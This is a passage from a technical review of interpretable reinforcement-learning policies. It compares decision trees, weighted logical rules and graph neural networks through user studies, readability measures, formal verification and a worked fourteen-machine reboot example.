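Showing players the tree had no measurable benefit over hiding it. With only ten people per condition, the study could have missed a small effect. A tree with two or three leaves may also be simple enough to work out by watching it play, in which case displaying it would add little.

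In the second kitchen, players who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it. Players there who were more familiar with decision trees also improved more from round to round. In the first kitchen, no group improved significantly over the rounds, and the neural network partner led to better results than any of the trees. In the second, the neural network partner also led to better results than every tree condition except editing, where the difference wasn't significant.

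The network was already a better player than the tree, so its advantage doesn't show that readability lowers performance. In simulations of the second kitchen, the network scored 295 and the tree 171. A simple handwritten strategy of passing ingredients across the counter scored 408, and none of the human teams came close.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also tested tree policies with human partners in Overcooked. In all five kitchens, a tree that used predictions of the partner's behaviour earned a higher average reward than two reduced versions. These rewards don't show that people could follow the tree, because a good partner can raise the team's reward without the human understanding its policy.

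None of these experiments tests an LNN or a GNN with people. The if-else program in the highway study is the closest to a set of logical rules, but it is a rewritten decision tree. The study doesn't test the weights of an LNN or rules about objects, such as "no machine above x is down".

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so researchers often count nodes or rules instead. This makes it difficult to compare different kinds of policy, because a node in a tree and a weight in a neural network require different amounts of work. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measures that apply to any policy:

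- The time a computer takes to choose one action, which stands in for the effort of working out the action by hand.
- The size of the policy in bytes, which stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

Every policy is first rewritten as plain Python, with each calculation written out and performed in sequence. For example, a linear policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three weighted sums, and the policy takes the action with the largest sum. Without this step, policies of the same type get almost the same result even when their numbers of parameters differ greatly, because optimized software hides the difference.

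Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 policies by imitation, including ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several variables, linear policies and small neural networks. Ordinary trees were faster than neural networks, but a network could take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy that best balanced speed and size against reward depended on the task. It was a neural network for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong. No policy solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables.

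The researchers say their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they ran no user study of their own. The studies they cite concern classification models, which people found easier to understand as trees than as equations. The measured times are consistent with this finding, but the sizes aren't always. The researchers point out that Lipton allowed for this when he argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. Because one of these sources would fit either result, the comparison only weakly supports the measures. A stronger test would give people the same policies and check whether the measures predict their errors and response times.

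People also find some steps hard that a computer does quickly. A computer multiplies a speed by 30.83 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but most people would need a calculator for the multiplication.

The time measure can also favour a bad policy, because it depends on which states the policy visits. Suppose only machine 1 in the machine chain is down. The correct tree reboots it after one test, and from then on every machine is up and each decision takes thirteen tests. If the first leaf rebooted machine 2 instead, machine 1 would stay down forever and the operator would earn nothing, but every decision would take one test, so the broken tree would look much more readable by average decision time.

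Other work already uses these measures. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes its pruned trees as quantitatively interpretable because they are smaller by this kind of measure. Pruning makes a tree shorter to read, but the measure doesn't test whether people understand the tree any better.

### What size leaves out

A small policy can use tests that mean little to its reader. Chakraborty and colleagues discuss binary decision diagrams, which can be very compact because they share repeated parts. These diagrams store each number as a series of bits and test one bit at a time. If a temperature between 0 and 31 is stored in five bits, the test "temperature ≤ 19" becomes up to three tests, on the bits worth 16, 8 and 4. A person can follow these tests mechanically but has to convert them back into a temperature to see why they matter. Chakraborty and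 colleagues therefore require an explainable policy to be small and to relate its decisions to the real states of the system, though their experiments measure only size.

The same problem arises when a neural network supplies the predicates. If a network decides from camera images which machines in the chain are down, the rule for rebooting them stays just as short, but counting its conditions ignores the network's computation. Someone looking at the machines may predict the wrong action when the network misclassifies an image. A user study would also miss this problem if it gave participants the predicates instead of the images. The Overcooked trees used high-level features that the researchers had defined, so the results provide little evidence about how well people can follow features that a network has learned.

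Agents can behave similarly even when their rules differ. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, compared a handwritten logical agent with three neural agents in a small cave game. They trained a decision tree to imitate each agent and turned every path into a rule. They counted two rules as matching if they shared at least 60% of their combined conditions. The agents had similar success rates, but their rules overlapped only partly.

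The researchers interpret this as a difference in strategy, but the order of the tests can also produce it. Suppose an agent grabs an object if p and q are both true, and otherwise moves on. One tree tests p first and the other tests q first:

| Action | Rule if the tree tests p first | Rule if the tree tests q first |
|---|---|---|
| Move on | not p | not q |
| Move on | p and not q | q and not p |
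| Grab | p and q | p and q |

The trees always choose the same action as each other, but only the rule for grabbing has a match by the 60% standard. "Not p" and "q and not p" share one of two conditions, or 50%, which is below the standard. Comparing the actions that two policies take in the same states would avoid this problem.

People may not see what a policy will achieve over time, even when every test in it is clear. Anyone can follow the earlier tree that reboots machine 5 if it is down and machine 10 otherwise, but a person has to think about what happens after each reboot to notice that the tree never repairs machine 1. Asking people to predict the next action, as in the highway study, doesn't measure this kind of understanding.

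One remedy is to show how a policy moves between states. Saulières describes abstracted policy graphs, in which each node stands for a group of similar states and gives the action the policy takes there. The edges show the probability of moving from one group to another. For the faulty tree, such a graph could have a node for "machine 1 is down, machine 5 is up" whose only edge leads back to itself, which would make the endless loop visible. But grouping states can hide important differences, and a graph with hundreds of nodes would again be hard to read.

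### Checking by machine

A program can sometimes prove that a policy has a property that no person could check by reading the policy. This benefit is separate from readability, because people can't predict the policy's next action from a proof that it is safe.

Trees are relatively easy to verify because each path is a list of simple conditions that leads to a fixed action. For the chain, suppose we want to prove that the 27-node tree repairs every machine within fourteen steps. It's enough to show that, whenever any machine is down, the tree reboots one that is down. A program can check this leaf by leaf:

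1. Collect the conditions on the path to the leaf. For the third leaf, machines 1 and 2 are up and machine 3 is down.
2. Add the condition that some machine is down but the machine this leaf reboots is up.
3. Ask a solver whether any state satisfies all these conditions.

For the first thirteen leaves, the path already requires the rebooted machine to be down, so no such state exists. At the last leaf, machines 1 to 13 are up, so if any machine is down, it must be machine 14. Fourteen checks therefore cover all 16,384 states. Each reboot lowers the number of down machines by one, so fourteen steps are always enough. The same procedure rejects the tree that tests only machine 5 and returns a counterexample, such as the state where only machine 1 is down. Like the earlier proofs for the chain, this one assumes machines never fail at random.

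VIPER, which copies a neural network into a tree, was an early use of this idea in reinforcement learning. Saulières lists three kinds of properties that could be checked on its trees. What counts as correct depends on the task, and in Pong the aim was to prove that the policy never loses. Stability means that the system eventually settles at its goal. Robustness means that the action stays the same in nearby states. For example, if a robot at x = 1.5 turns left because x ≤ 2, and every other action requires x > 2, its position can increase by up to 0.5 without changing the action. A later method, MoËT, uses several trees and a function that selects among them. One version turns the whole policy into a formula that the solver Z3 can check.

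It's harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from the tree itself. Kohler and colleagues point out that Bastani and colleagues used different software for trees and neural networks when comparing verification times. Kohler's group therefore tested only neural networks. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in a certain region would lead to a certain range of actions. When the answer was no, the time needed to prove it rose exponentially with the network's complexity. But random questions may have little to do with real dangers, and they acknowledge that choosing questions that cover every risk is an open problem.

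Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tested networks with a more readable structure. The first layer turns the state into true-or-false conditions, such as y ≤ 5. In the next layer, each neuron is an exact AND or OR of selected conditions. The last layer gives each action a score:

score(a) = b(a) + Σ W(a, i) φᵢ(s)

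Here φᵢ(s) is 1 if formula i is true in state s and 0 otherwise. The bias b(a) and the weights W(a, i) are learned. The policy takes the available action with the highest score. A person may be able to read each formula, but the networks had between 128 and 512 formula neurons, so adding up the scores by hand would be impractical.

The researchers trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 planning problems with random outcomes, then checked whether each network's policy could ever reach an unsafe state before its goal. The verification method groups states by which conditions they satisfy, and links one group to another if the policy could move from some state in the first to some state in the second. The policy is safe if no chain of links leads from the start to an unsafe state. Such a chain may exist only because of the grouping, so when the program finds one, it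 adds conditions and tries again until it can decide.

Within 24 hours, the program finished checking only 5 of the 26 original networks. It finished 12 formula networks trained to copy the teacher's chosen action and 16 trained to copy its estimated value for every action. In one case, the checking time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. Using conditions from the problem description, instead of a separate input for every possible value of a variable, also helped by making the formulas about five times smaller.

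However, most of the verdicts for formula networks were "unsafe". The program proved that four networks trained on action values were safe, the same number as for the original networks. Networks trained on the teacher's choices usually performed as well as the teacher, but on six problems, even the best-performing networks trained on action values reached the goal 50 to 70 percentage points less often. A policy that goes in circles forever counts as safe if it never enters an unsafe state, so a safety proof alone doesn't show that a policy is useful.

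The comparison also favours the formula networks because, for each problem, Putrich and colleagues chose the one with the best verification result from twelve combinations of settings, but had only one teacher. They also used different solvers for the two kinds of network, so the logical structure may not be the only reason for the faster verification.

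## One problem written in all three forms

The chain of fourteen machines is an artificial example, not a published benchmark. Its optimal policy is to reboot the topmost machine that is down, which is simple enough to write by hand as a tree, a logical rule and a graph neural network. These three versions show how compactly each form can express the policy. Nobody has trained them, so they don't show whether a learning algorithm would find it.

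### The policy as a tree

Suppose each inner node tests whether one machine is up. The tree described earlier tests machines 1 to 13 in order, so it has 13 tests, all on its longest path. No optimal tree has fewer tests or a smaller depth.

To see why, take the state where only machine 14 is down. Its path through the tree must end in a leaf that reboots machine 14. If this path skipped the test for some machine k from 1 to 13, the state with machines k and 14 down would follow the same path. The tree would then reboot machine 14, although the only optimal action is to reboot machine k. The path must therefore test all of machines 1 to 13. Since each test checks one machine, the tree has at least 13 tests and a depth of at least 13.

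A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so there are at least six machines that it never reboots. When every machine is up, the state passes through at most three tests to a leaf that reboots one machine. If a machine outside those tests fails alone, the state reaches the same leaf. Unless that leaf reboots the failed machine, the reboot changes nothing and the tree repeats it forever. The tree can therefore reliably repair at most four machines, the three in the tests and the one in the leaf.

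Suppose exactly one machine, chosen uniformly at random, is down at the start, and γ is 0.9. If machine j stays down forever, the reward is j − 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10(j − 1). Failures near the top lose the most reward, so the best tree of depth 3 repairs machines 1 to 4. Its average value is 101, compared with the optimal 140. Random reboots eventually repair whatever is down and average 98, so the tree's normalized return is only 0.07.

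Tests on groups of machines make the tree much shallower. Testing whether any of machines 1 to 7 is down halves the candidates for the topmost down machine, so each path needs at most four tests to find it. The tree still needs 14 leaves and therefore 13 tests in total.

| Policy | Depth | Machines it repairs if they fail alone | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tree with single-machine tests | 3 | 4 | 101 |
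| Best tree with group tests | 3 | 8 | 125 |
| Optimal tree with single-machine tests | 13 | 14 | 140 |
| Optimal tree with group tests | 4 | 14 | 140 |
| Random reboots | – | 14 | 98 |

The shallower tree isn't necessarily easier to follow. Kinská and colleagues point out that how easily people understand a tree depends on how complex its tests are as well as on its size. Here a person may have to look at seven machines to answer the first test. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance, since fourteen machines form 16,383 possible groups.

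The chain is a hard case for small trees because nothing changes unless the operator changes it. In the full SysAdmin problem, random failures alter the state, so a tree that is stuck at one leaf may later reach another. Vos and Verwer tested two such networks, each with eight computers and therefore 256 states. Their depth-3 OMDT trees had normalized returns of 0.92 and 0.58, while VIPER's had 0.88 and 0.59. The solver did not prove either OMDT tree optimal within two hours, so it isn't clear how much of the loss on the second network comes from the size limit. They suggest that a future version could use the separate variables that make up each state instead of listing every state.

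### The policy as a rule

The policy has fourteen rules when it is written for named machines. The rule for machine k has k conditions: machine k is down, and each of the k − 1 machines above it is up. The rules have 105 conditions in total, while the tree uses only 13 tests because its paths share them.

In an LNN, the rule for machine 14 is an AND with fourteen inputs, which needs a threshold α above 14/15, or about 0.933. Riegel and colleagues use one α for the whole network, so this rule also sets the threshold for the rule about machine 2, which would otherwise need only α > 2/3. They leave a separate α for each neuron to future work. One advantage of a high threshold is that the network can learn more freely. Sen and colleagues describe α as controlling this freedom, because the constraints don't apply to inputs between 1 − α and α.

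With variables instead of names, one line covers a chain of any length:

reboot x if x is down and no machine above x is down

As explained earlier, this version also avoids the limit on α, but it depends on the relation "above". Suppose the input contains only next(y, x), meaning that machine y is directly above machine x. We can then look further up the chain one link at a time, in the way that Ståhlberg and colleagues define paths in planning problems:

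A₁(x) = ∃y (next(y, x) and down(y))

Aₖ(x) = ∃y (next(y, x) and Aₖ₋₁(y))

Aₖ(x) is true if the machine k places above x is down. The policy reboots x if x is down and A₁(x) to A₁₃(x) are all false. For a chain of thirty-four machines, the rule needs the formulas up to A₃₃, so it grows with the chain.

No first-order formula that uses only "down" and "next" can solve this for chains of every length. By a standard theorem of logic, every first-order formula about a single object x has a fixed radius, and it can't distinguish two objects whose surroundings look the same within that radius. In a long enough chain, two down machines can be farther than that radius from each other and from both ends. The formula is then true of both machines or of neither, although the operator should reboot only the upper one.

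Without "above", a rule that works for every length must therefore be recursive, like the earlier rule that reboots a machine if it is clear and down. Machine 1 is always clear, and any other machine is clear if the machine directly above it is clear and up.

With machines 5 and 10 down, each application of this definition adds one more clear machine below machine 1. Machine 5 becomes clear at the fourth application, and the process ends there because machine 6 can't become clear while machine 5 is down. The recursive rule is as easy to read as the one with "above", but a person may have to apply the definition thirteen times to reach a decision.

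Small uncertainties can also add up over repeated deductions. Suppose only machine 14 is down, and the sensors give every other machine a value of 0.98 for "up". If β and all weights are 1, the shortfalls add up over thirteen steps, and "machine 14 is clear" gets a value of only 0.74. The rule with "above" uses only the lowest sensor value and gets 0.98. The LNN's constraints prevent the loss in the recursive version. With α = 0.8, weights of 1.5 and β = 1.4, the AND of 1 and 0.98 is 1.37 before clamping and 1 afterwards, so no error carries over to the next step.

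### The policy as a graph neural network

Suppose each machine is a node and edges connect only adjacent machines. The edges have no direction, but the input marks machine 1 as the top. After the last round of message passing, a small network scores each machine using only that machine's final vector, and the policy reboots the machine with the highest score.

The mark is essential when machines 5 and 10 are down. Machine 5 has four machines above it and nine below, while machine 10 has nine above and four below. The graph is therefore its own mirror image, so without the mark the two machines would have identical vectors after any number of rounds.

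The Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure checks which nodes a network can distinguish. It starts by giving nodes with the same input the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour keep a common colour only if their neighbours' colours also match. Ståhlberg and colleagues cite the result that a standard GNN always puts nodes with the same colour in the same class. The table shows which machines first affect each vector in each round.

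| Round | Machine 5 | Machine 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | itself, down | itself, down |
| 1 | 4 and 6, both up | 9 and 11, both up |
| 2 | 3 and 7, both up | 8 and 12, both up |
| 3 | 2 and 8, both up | 7 and 13, both up |
| 4 | 1 and 9, both up, 1 has the mark | 6 and 14, both up, no mark |

After three rounds, the vectors of machines 5 and 10 are identical, so their scores are equal whatever weights the network has learned, and the policy can't rank machine 5 above machine 10. More training or longer vectors wouldn't help. Giving the scoring network the sum of all the vectors, as some Q-value networks do, wouldn't help either, because the sum is the same for both machines. Random numbers in the starting vectors would break the tie, but they contain no information about which machine is higher.

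The fourth round separates the two machines, because the mark reaches machine 5 but not machine 10. The recursive rule likewise needed four applications to make machine 5 clear, because in both cases information travels from the top one link at a time. Any fixed number of rounds fails on a long enough chain. For example, with 30 rounds and a hundred machines, machines 33 and 66 would have identical vectors if only those two were down.

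A network that estimates state values could not choose between rebooting machine 5 and machine 10 from those values alone, because either reboot leaves one machine down and leads to a state with a value of 140. The choice depends on the immediate rewards of 9 and 4, which the policy would have to get from a model of the chain.

With edges for "above", one round is enough and the mark is unnecessary. The edges must have a direction, because otherwise every machine would be connected to every other and the order would be lost. These edges also take more computation, since their number rises from 13 to 91 for fourteen machines and from 99 to 4,950 for a hundred.

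PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, lets people define such additional relations from existing ones. Ståhlberg and colleagues added four of them to Logistics, including one that links each package directly to the city it is in. The number of test instances solved then rose from 17 to all 28. Without the rule against revisiting states, it rose only from 0 to 4, so the added relations alone didn't make the learned values reliable.

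In the chain, the same knowledge shortens all three versions. Group tests such as "is any of machines 1 to 7 down?" make the tree shallower, and the relation "above" lets the rule work without recursion and the network with fewer rounds. The length of a policy can therefore depend as much on how well the problem is described as on the form of the policy.

### The forms side by side

The next table compares the three forms. Its middle column covers LNNs and related methods that learn weighted rules. The tree results come mostly from small MDPs and models of protocols, the rule results from simple games, and the GNN results from deterministic planning. Because the benchmarks differ, we can't tell which form performs best by comparing scores across columns.

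| | Decision tree | Logical rules | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | Named state variables and possible tests. Depending on the method, also a teacher, a simulator or all transition probabilities | Predicates, facts about each state, and usually a template or language for the rules | Objects and relations, and often solved small instances for training |
| What a person sees | Every test between the root and the chosen action | Conditions and weights, which are easiest to read when each weight is 0 or 1 | The input facts and the final scores. Anything more needs an explainer or distillation |
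| Guarantees | The best tree of a given size if the search finishes, as it did for Vos and Verwer on 7 of 13 problems. With dtControl2+ε, a value within ε of the optimum from the initial state | LNN neurons keep their logical meaning if the constraints hold without slack. This guarantees nothing about reward | None about reward on larger instances, although theory identifies some policies that a standard network can't express |
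| Growth with problem size | One more test for each machine in the chain. The search for the best tree grows much faster | Rules with variables stay the same, but the tables of objects grow with each added variable | The weights stay the same, but messages increase with the number of relations, and distant objects need more rounds |
| Typical failure | No tests for components added later. On a shared network with five stations, a tree learned on two and three scored 0.05, compared with an optimum of 0.70 | A missing predicate, a wrong fact, or a change in behaviour when someone simplifies the weights. In one game, setting them all to 1 cut the return from 5.66 to 0.51 | Different situations that look identical to the network. On large Logistics problems, a standard network solved 50%, while one that also used pairs of objects solved 100% |
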